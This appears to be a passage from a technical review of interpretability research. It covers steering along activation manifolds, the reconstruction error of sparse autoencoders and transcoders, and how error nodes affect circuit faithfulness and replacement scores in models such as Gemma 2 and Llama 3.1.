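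In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a closed spline through the seven averages. When they moved the activation along this curve from one answer to another, probability shifted smoothly from each day to the next, whereas moving it in a straight line often made probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

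They also fitted a curve through the model's seven average output distributions, to represent its normal behaviour, and added up the steered outputs' distances from it. The total was 0.34 for steering along the activation curve and 0.93 for steering in a straight line. The comparison is not quite even, because steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components of the activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. To test the link in reverse, they chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42.

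These results are good evidence that the order of the days on the curve matters for the output. They are weaker evidence about what lies between neighbouring days, because the curve for normal outputs also passes through only seven averages and is interpolated between them. A steered output can lie close to that curve without resembling anything the model normally produces. The same study's experiment with ages gives stronger evidence about intermediate values. It had a separate average for each age from 10 to 100, so a path from 36 to 91 passed through many values that the model had represented.

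The studies differ in several ways that could explain their conclusions:

| | Engels and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, main steering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Position | The day's name | Just before the answer | The day's name |
| Prompts | Short phrases with a time of day | Weekday arithmetic | Ordinary sentences |
| Measure | Location in the weekday plane | Probabilities of the seven days | Output probabilities and late activations |

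The prompts do not seem to be the reason. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic questions and found the same steps when they steered the day's name at layer 2. When they steered the position before the answer at layer 28, they found the smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues had reported.

That comparison changes both the layer and the meaning of the ring. At the day's name, the ring represents the day in the question, while just before the answer it represents the day the model is about to output. At layer 2, the answer isn't yet present at the position just before it, so nobody could steer it there. Little computation remains after layer 28 to turn a smooth change into a jump, so smoothness there is only weak evidence of continuity. Steps at layer 2 are also inconclusive, since plateaus sharpen with every later layer. A useful control would be to steer a clearly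 continuous quantity at layer 2. If that also produced steps, the steps for weekdays would be little evidence of anything specific to weekdays.

The two studies largely agree about uncertainty. When Wurgaft and colleagues made the weekday questions harder for Llama 3.1 70B by adding up to 20 days, the answers formed a separate ring for each range of difficulty. Steering around the rings for harder questions still produced the days in order, but the model was less certain of each. In both studies, a model's uncertainty mostly changes which ring an activation is on, or how far it lies from the centre, rather than its angle.

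### Testing a suspected gap

Each of the following tests can mislead when used alone. The first and last show where the network places activations, while the middle two show how later layers respond to them.

1. **Check the density of natural activations.** Collect activations from ordinary text and plot individual points rather than averages. If the label is a word that can be swapped, subtract the average over all its values in the same context. If points still fill the space, there is no gap.
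2. **Measure sensitivity across the gap.** Change the activation early and measure the response late, both along the curve and over all directions, while keeping the activation's length constant. Do the same at places where no gap is suspected, as Cacioli did at 15 and 150, and for a quantity known to be continuous. A peak found only in the gap suggests that later layers treat its two sides as different states.
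3. **Steer across it in small steps.** Record all the output probabilities, because the top answer will jump at some point even if the change is gradual. Compare the effect with that of random steps of the same length. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, sample points all along a fitted spline, including between the averages, steer with each one and check whether the resulting text mentions the concept. This can reveal a curve that passes through meaningless activations, but a model that rounds every point to the nearest weekday would pass.
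4. **Write inputs that should fall inside it.** Include controls of the same length that have nothing to do with the quantity, such as "very rainy" for the time of day. If the new inputs fill the gap and the controls don't, the original sample was too narrow. If they gather at its two ends, the network may hold discrete states, or it may store the intermediate value off the curve. Subtracting each cluster's average and searching the remainder can distinguish the two, and steering along any direction found there tests whether the model uses it. If no input can express an intermediate value, the gap may only reflect the world.

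## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

A linear probe only has to predict one label, so it doesn't need to account for the whole activation. In the hundred-coordinate example, it could ignore 99 coordinates without making any error. An SAE's training objective, by contrast, covers every coordinate of the activation h. Researchers also call the SAE's reconstruction residual, e = h − ĥ, SAE error or dark matter.

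The part that SAEs fail to reconstruct can be large. Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million dictionary directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. According to Shi and colleagues, each of these SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

Each input has an error vector, which researchers can study much like an activation. They can try to predict it, train a second SAE on it, or add part of it back to the reconstruction and run the rest of the network on the result.

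### TopK and JumpReLU

The basic SAE has a penalty on the sum of its coefficients, which makes all of them too small. Suppose an activation equals a times one dictionary direction. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives the coefficient z = a − λ/2, so the SAE picks the right direction but leaves an error of λ/2. Two newer designs avoid this by limiting how many coefficients are nonzero instead of penalising their size. A dictionary direction together with its coefficient is called a latent, and a latent is active when its coefficient isn't zero.

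Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a TopK encoder,

z = TopK(W_in(h − b)),

which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² alone. A JumpReLU encoder gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. If pᵢ is the coefficient before thresholding, then

zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

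Some SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to the number of active latents. That number can vary from one input to the next, whereas a TopK SAE always has k active latents.

### A power law with a floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 family, including one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 itself. For n latents, of which k are active, the following formula fitted the GPT-4 errors:

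L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k) · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term doesn't depend on n and sets a lower bound on L.

With k = 32, the formula gives a floor of 0.20. At 16 million latents the first term is about 0.10, so the floor makes up two thirds of the error. Halving the first term would take about 70 times as many latents. Raising k to 128 active latents lowers the floor only to 0.18. The formula applies only when k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

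The floor surprised Gao and colleagues because an SAE with enough latents to cover every possible direction could reconstruct any activation with just one of them active, although its dictionary would reveal nothing about the network. They suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones resemble random noise. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the error fell in proportion to n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents. For GPT-2 small's activations, which have a similar number of dimensions, it fell in proportion to about n^−0.26. Halving the error therefore takes about 14 times as many latents for the activations and about 34 million times as many for the noise.

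The error from a noise component would therefore look like a floor at any trainable size, even though it would still be falling. Shi and colleagues stress that the fitted constant is an extrapolation beyond the measured sizes, not a proven limit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a related result for dictionaries of perpendicular directions. If variation is spread evenly over many dimensions and k stays fixed, the share of it that a TopK code recovers shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

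### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of what SAEs fail to reconstruct is predictable rather than pure noise. They studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 for fitting and the rest for testing.

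They first trained a linear probe to predict the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², from the activation. Its R² was between 0.70 and 0.95 for most SAEs, and lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

SAEs of different sizes also tend to fail on the same inputs. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. A larger SAE reconstructs most inputs a little better but still reconstructs the difficult ones poorly.

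Next, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the whole error vector. The average R² across coordinates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents. The hundred-coordinate example shows why an SAE's error might be linearly predictable. If an SAE drops the first ten coordinates, its error is (x₁, …, x₁₀, 0, …, 0), which is a linear function of the activation.

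The map did more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the activations. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activations. If the map had only corrected length, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activations, and the similarity would have been near 1.

According to the abstract, about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. This figure is an R² averaged over coordinates, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, is not the share of the total variance explained. Suppose the error has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the map explains 10% of the first and 90% of the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the map explains only 10.8% of the total variance.

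### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the map's prediction the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. They measure the nonlinear error by adding the linear error back to the reconstruction and computing how much of the activation's variance is still unexplained.

In the two middle layers they studied most closely, this nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries widened, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. In the other layers they tested, it fell somewhat. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the fitted total FVU is

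0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317.

The fit gives an error of about 0.31 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.22 for one with a million. In the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal, at roughly 0.16 each. If the nonlinear part stays at 0.16, the linear part falls to about 0.06 at a million latents. The fitted floor of 0.186 is slightly above 0.16, so some linear error would remain however many latents were added.

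Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the 16,000-latent SAE's errors to see whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ in kind. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use each description to predict where the latent would be active. The predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

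Both differences are small, and both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained. The nonlinear part is harder to describe with sparse features, but the experiment doesn't show that it contains no such features. In the length test, the size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction, the model's loss rose. Adding back either part of the error recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than expected.

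### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

The encoder could cause errors by activating the wrong latents. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that selects latents one at a time to reduce the error. With the same number of active latents, the total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

At layer 20, they also tried to predict the error from the outputs of other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's activation and on the attention and MLP updates. These outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% in the total error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because the error is computed by subtracting that output.

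Another approach is to train SAEs on a narrower range of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained them on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs, and their errors were less linearly predictable. Both results make sense if the linearly predictable error consists largely of features that a general-purpose dictionary has no room for.

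The nonlinear FVU, however, was higher for the medical SAEs. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error itself grew. The amount of nonlinear error therefore depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the network. The paper instead describes the result as a smaller error with a larger nonlinear fraction.

### Three possible sources of error

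Engels and colleagues propose a model to explain their results. They assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component:

h = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(h).

Each yᵢ is the direction of a feature, and wᵢ is its strength, which is zero on most inputs. The dense component is whatever doesn't fit into a small number of linear dimensions, such as noise. If an SAE learns only the m most common features, and learns them imperfectly, its error has three sources:

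e = (unlearned features) + Dense(h) + Introduced(h).

The introduced error is the difference between the true contribution of the m learned features and the SAE's version of it. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, while the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error.

The model gives an explanation for why a probe can predict the size of the error. Suppose the unlearned features are perpendicular and each is either off or on with strength sᵢ. The squared length of their sum is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, which a probe with weights Σ sᵢyᵢ computes exactly. If the strengths vary from input to input, the prediction gets worse. For example, if they are independent and follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the best R² is 9/11, about 0.82.

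Most of the results fit the model, but other explanations could account for them too:

| Result | Explanation in the model | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the error is linearly predictable | Unlearned features add to the squared length separately | A direction that marks difficult kinds of text would also predict it |
| Part of the error vector is linearly predictable | Unlearned features point in directions the SAE ignores | The dense component may be linearly predictable too |
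| The predictable share falls as dictionaries widen | Larger SAEs have learned more features | Any account in which wider SAEs miss less linear structure predicts this |
| The nonlinear part stays about the same size | The introduced error hardly depends on width | The model assumes this and doesn't explain it |
| Large and small SAEs fail on the same inputs | Most of the error is dense or introduced, and neither changes much with width | Inputs with many rare features would also be difficult for both |

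To test whether a linear map can separate the sources, Engels and colleagues took an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, and ran them through the SAE again. They deleted latents to simulate unlearned features, added noise to the input to simulate the dense component, and added noise to the output to simulate the introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output.

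A second test failed. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated an SAE that had learned some of these directions perfectly and the others not at all. The simulation had no dense component or introduced error, so the reconstruction and the linear error together should have explained all the variance. Instead, the explained variance dipped when the SAE had learned an intermediate share of the directions. They suspect that random directions don't resemble a network's real features closely enough, and earlier work supports this.

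The failure still shows that unlearned features can end up in the nonlinear error. The pair of superposed features in the first section, h = f₁ − f₂, gives a simpler example. Suppose an SAE has learned only f₁ and outputs ĥ = ReLU(h). The error is −1 when f₂ alone is on and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction of this error from h has an R² of about 0.5, so about half of the error would count as nonlinear, although all of it comes from one unlearned feature with its own direction.

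Shi and colleagues point out that "nonlinear" here refers only to what a linear fit leaves unexplained, which need not consist of nonlinear features. The split also doesn't separate what the SAE could still learn from what it never could.

### Dense latents

The model's dense component is a hypothesis, but there is good evidence that some signals in language models are active on a large share of inputs. Many SAEs contain latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens, and it was unclear whether these dense latents were an artifact of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect, so the dense latents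 reflect something in the activations.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. A model needs the token's position for almost every prediction, so it makes sense that this signal is nearly always present. Other dense latents promote words that begin with a particular letter, or help control how spread out the model's predictions are.

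These latents are part of the reconstruction, so they can't directly explain the error. They also differ from the dense component in the model above, which by definition doesn't fit into a few linear dimensions. But each active dense latent takes one of the SAE's limited slots, leaving fewer for other features. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small channel exempt from the sparsity limit, which could carry such signals.

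### Curved surfaces

Curved features are another possible source of error. The half circle from an earlier section shows how the error shrinks as an SAE divides a curve among more latents. Suppose the dictionary has m evenly spaced directions along the half circle, and only one is active at a time. The average squared error is then approximately

π²/(12m²),

or 0.8% of the activation's squared length for m = 10 and 0.008% for m = 100. With enough latents, the error can be as small as we like, so the curve doesn't create a floor.

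The number of dimensions matters more for how quickly the error falls as latents are added. When n latents cover a q-dimensional surface in this way, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/q). Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many latents when q = 1 and 32 times as many when q = 10.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for such effects in 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate a floor. At the six layers with more widths, the estimated floor within each model was higher where the activations were more curved and had higher intrinsic dimension, meaning they varied locally in more directions.

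Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real networks, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two separately. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variance in how quickly the error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error of the widest SAEs, accounting for 51% of the variance compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

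This is good evidence that curvature makes reconstruction harder, but the widest dictionaries had only 4,096 latents. Zaher and colleagues don't claim that the error would persist at unlimited width, and Shi and colleagues caution that curvature alone doesn't imply an error floor.

### Board positions that probes can read

Variance doesn't show whether an SAE has kept a particular property. To test for one, researchers need a network whose features they can list in advance. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small transformers trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. The models' only input is lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the position of the pieces from the models' activations.

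For chess, the list of properties includes whether each of the 12 kinds of piece is on each of the 64 squares, which makes 768 properties. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on the model's activations after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways, both based on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises false alarms and misses:

- **Coverage** takes the single latent that best detects each property and averages these latents' F1 scores.
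- **Board reconstruction** can combine several latents. It keeps those that are right at least 95% of the time when they are active, and predicts that a piece is on a square if any of the latents for that property is active.

Shi and colleagues give the best chess results:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs trained on a random, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

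The SAEs found information that the model had learned, but less of it than the probes did. The dictionary often has no latent for a particular piece on a particular square, even though the probes show that the model represents almost all of these combinations.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that many properties are spread over several latents. For example, a latent might detect a knight on f3 only in one common arrangement of pieces. Neither score measures the reconstruction residual directly, and both ignore how strongly a latent is active, so a property with a low score could still be present in ĥ. Training the same probes on ĥ and on e would show how much information the SAE has lost.

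Some low scores have other causes. Even linear probes had an F1 below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, such as pins, and the SAEs did worst on the same concepts. High scores can also mislead. At layer 1, where the model has little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was 0.52 because many pieces were still on their starting squares. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

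Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved the board scores, but the usual label-free measures did not distinguish the two sizes. A low FVU is therefore a poor guide to whether the dictionary contains a given property. For language models, Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. This was true with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data from a new source, though the SAE classifiers did better on some individual data sets.

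### Low error with the wrong directions

Even an SAE with no error at all may have the wrong dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest possible case, where every activation is a multiple of one direction v. Take a direction u perpendicular to v and an angle θ, and define

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

The u parts cancel when these two directions are added, so v = (d₊ + d₋)/(2 cos θ). An SAE can therefore rebuild any positive multiple of v by activating both directions, and any negative multiple by activating their opposites. The reconstruction is perfect even at θ = 80°, where both directions are nearly perpendicular to v. At this angle, removing one of the two active latents raises the squared error from zero to more than eight times the squared length of the activation. Another SAE could use a different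 u and also reach zero error with an almost entirely different dictionary.

Tests on artificial data suggest that training doesn't always avoid such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs at once), explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) in the dictionary.

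Newer designs are meant to learn better features, even if they reconstruct activations less well. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries. The smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages it to learn general features, and the larger ones add detail. On SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Shi and colleagues review, a Matryoshka design came first on five, although it was only average at reconstructing activations with few latents. Chanin (2026) later advised against using two of the eight tests, partly because SAEs' scores on them could fall during training.

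The ranking also depends on the data. In the experiment with random directions, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of the true directions and a Matryoshka SAE found 0.03%. The Matryoshka SAE's nested design gave it no advantage because those directions had no hierarchy of general and specific features.

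## Whether the autoencoder's error affects the model's output

When researchers replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions get worse. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both contribute. One possible explanation is that the error contains information that later layers need, in which case an account of the model in terms of SAE latents is incomplete. Another is that the reconstruction is an unnatural vector that later layers process badly, in which case much of the damage is a by-product of the SAE.

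### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. Gurnee replaced each activation h either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from h, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The measure was the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the replacement. It is zero if nothing changes. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

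Gurnee called these errors "pathological". Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but when Gurnee shortened the originals by the same amount, the output hardly changed, so the direction of the error was responsible. The reconstructions did about as much harm as a random point on some tokens and far more on others.

Gurnee acknowledged that the random points may have been too easy a comparison. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all dimensions, while real activations vary mostly in some of them. Suppose only 500 of 1,000 dimensions affect the model's output. About half of a random error's squared length then falls in the other 500, while an SAE error may lie entirely in the dimensions that matter. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so an SAE error of the same length would raise it about twice as much without being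 unusual in any other way.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed Gurnee's result and then tried a fairer baseline. It moved h in the direction x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are activations from two unrelated inputs. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is too, so it should affect the model more than a random direction does. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) had earlier used x₁ − h, but that direction partly deletes the original activation, which does a lot of harm by itself.

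Compared with the new baseline, the errors no longer looked pathological on average. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents all had about the same KL divergence as the baseline, but the gap varied considerably at other layers.

This removes the reason for thinking that SAE errors are exceptionally harmful, but they still do about as much damage as adding an equally long vector in the direction of the difference between two unrelated texts' activations. Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output rather than the activation. Those SAEs make larger errors but change the predictions less, so the length of an error is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

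### Error nodes

A circuit is a graph showing how the parts of a model that produce some behaviour influence one another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built circuits out of SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The graph has one node for each active latent and one error node for the whole reconstruction residual. Including error nodes makes the graph reproduce the model exactly, but nobody knows what these nodes represent. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in these SAEs.

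To find out which nodes matter, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For this pair, the score m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in m when the model runs on the first prompt but that node is given the value it has on the second. Measuring this separately for thousands of nodes would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

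They then tested whole circuits by replacing every node outside the circuit C with its average value. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here m(M) is the score of the full model and m(∅) is the score when every node is set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes achieved most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to achieve half of it.

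But those small circuits could include error nodes. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes in the residual stream, performance collapsed, and even large circuits could not restore it. Removing the error nodes of the MLP and attention outputs did much less damage. The architecture alone could explain much of this difference, because information that a dictionary drops from the residual stream cannot reach later layers by another path, while an MLP's output is only one of many updates to the stream.

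The error nodes could not do the task alone either. Removing a few important latents destroyed the model's performance, even with every error node still in place. Marks and colleagues also had the impression that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs. This makes sense if a better SAE's latents capture some of what a worse one leaves as error.

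They explained one circuit in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Its 86 nodes form a plausible explanation of how the model finds the subject and carries its number to the verb. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so most of the performance depends on nodes outside it.

### Subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B

A project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, examined what the residual-stream error nodes contain. It used the same kind of sentence with a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model should give "go" a higher probability than "goes".

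The researchers first found a problem with the faithfulness score. On many prompts the model was barely more confident in the right verb than in the wrong one, so the score's denominator was close to zero. For example, if m(∅) = 0.4, m(M) = 0.5 and m(C) = 1.4, the faithfulness is 10, and a few such prompts can dominate an average.

They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the full model's score was above 4. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Few individual prompts had a faithfulness near even the lower average, because the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

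Next, they replaced the error nodes at the last word with their averages in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They suspected the errors were helping the model build a "plural subject" feature that the SAE picks up at layer 18. Restoring that one latent to its normal value wasn't enough, but restoring the 25 most important latents in each of layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85.

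The repair does not show whether the earlier layers had lost information or had merely been disturbed by an unnatural input. By layer 18, those latents already contain much of the answer, so restoring their correct values would help in either case. The researchers recognised that a failed repair would have refuted their idea but that a successful one could not confirm it.

They also removed the errors from groups of neighbouring layers. Removing them from a short stretch of early layers made little difference, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Removing latents from an equally long stretch did less damage, even when the gradient estimates gave those latents more total influence than the errors. These comparisons are rough because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for the parts that are removed.

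### The replacement score

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method quantifies the error's influence. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

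When researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with the largest of these transcoders, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as an error node, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly.

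The next step is to work out how much influence passes through errors. For each node, they take the absolute values of its incoming edges and scale them to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path can start only at an input token or at an error.

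This is equivalent to a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs with probability equal to that input's share of the influence. It stops when it reaches a token or an error. The replacement score is the probability that it reaches a token.

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
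| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. It covers only one step at a time. The two kinds of transcoder have almost equal completeness scores, but their replacement scores differ greatly, mostly because their path lengths differ. A walk that avoids errors with probability 0.80 at each of 2.3 steps avoids them throughout with probability 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, the same calculation gives 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. The calculation is rough because real paths vary in length, but both results are close to the measured replacement scores.

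Cross-layer transcoders therefore score higher mainly because they need fewer steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven of only Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph puts them all in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may work through the longer chain, in which case the shorter graph misrepresents it.

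### Influence is not variance

With the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5%. These percentages measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that the error is more than three times as important as its size suggests.

Reconstruction error compares vectors at each layer and averages the results, while influence accumulates along paths. Measuring influence with absolute values also hides cancellation. If a node receives +5 from one error, −5 from another and +2 from a feature, the errors account for 10/12, or 83%, of the influence, although their contributions sum to zero.

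The replacement score also depends on how many features the graph has. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a comparison of four transcoder designs, JumpReLU left the most variance unexplained but had the second-highest replacement score. The paper's explanation is that JumpReLU had more active latents per token (452, compared with 360 for the best design), which gave influence more paths around the errors. At the extreme, a graph in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) that uses all of the MLPs' own neurons has no reconstruction error and a replacement score of 1, but this doesn't make the neurons any easier to understand.

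The method also fails on some prompts, which the average does not show. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data.

### Rival explanations

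At least three explanations could account for the damage that removing the errors does:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model builds some features over several layers, and SAEs miss the unfinished versions | Errors matter most before the finished feature appears, and a dictionary trained on several layers together should find the unfinished versions | In Gemma, errors mattered most in layers 11–18, but the project could not train a good joint dictionary |
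| Without the errors, later layers receive inputs that they never meet in normal use | Any realistic error should repair the damage, even one from a prompt with a different answer | Errors from other prompts shift the answer |
| The errors contain ordinary features that the SAE hasn't learned | Better dictionaries should move influence from errors to latents | Larger transcoders have higher replacement scores, with diminishing returns |

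The researchers on the Gemma project preferred the first explanation. Their main argument against the third was that about twelve SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, even though subject-verb agreement is very common in English. This is a fair point, but the SAEs are not independent. They come from the same family and have similar training objectives, so a feature that is too weak or too heavily penalized for one SAE to learn may also be missing from neighbouring SAEs.

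The evidence against the second explanation is also weaker than it looks. If an error node's value on a plural-subject prompt is replaced by its value on a singular-subject prompt, the model moves towards the singular verb, so the error contains information about the prompt. But suppose the SAE has learned a plural feature and reconstructs only 90% of its strength. The remaining 10% would be in the error on plural prompts but not on singular ones. Swapping the errors would then change the activation along the plural direction, even though the SAE had missed no feature.

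An SAE can also produce sudden changes in the error when the model's activation changes only slightly. If a small change pushes one of a TopK SAE's latents just past another at the cutoff θ, the reconstruction jumps by

θ(d_new − d_old),

where the two directions are those of the latent that enters and the latent that leaves. The activation doesn't jump, so the error has to jump by the opposite amount. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows that such switches are common. Removing one latent at layer 3 of Pythia-70M changed which latents the SAE selected at layer 4 in 84% of cases. Translated back into activations, the entering and leaving latents amounted to a larger change than the one the model had made. Part of an error node's response to an intervention is thus the SAE's own doing.

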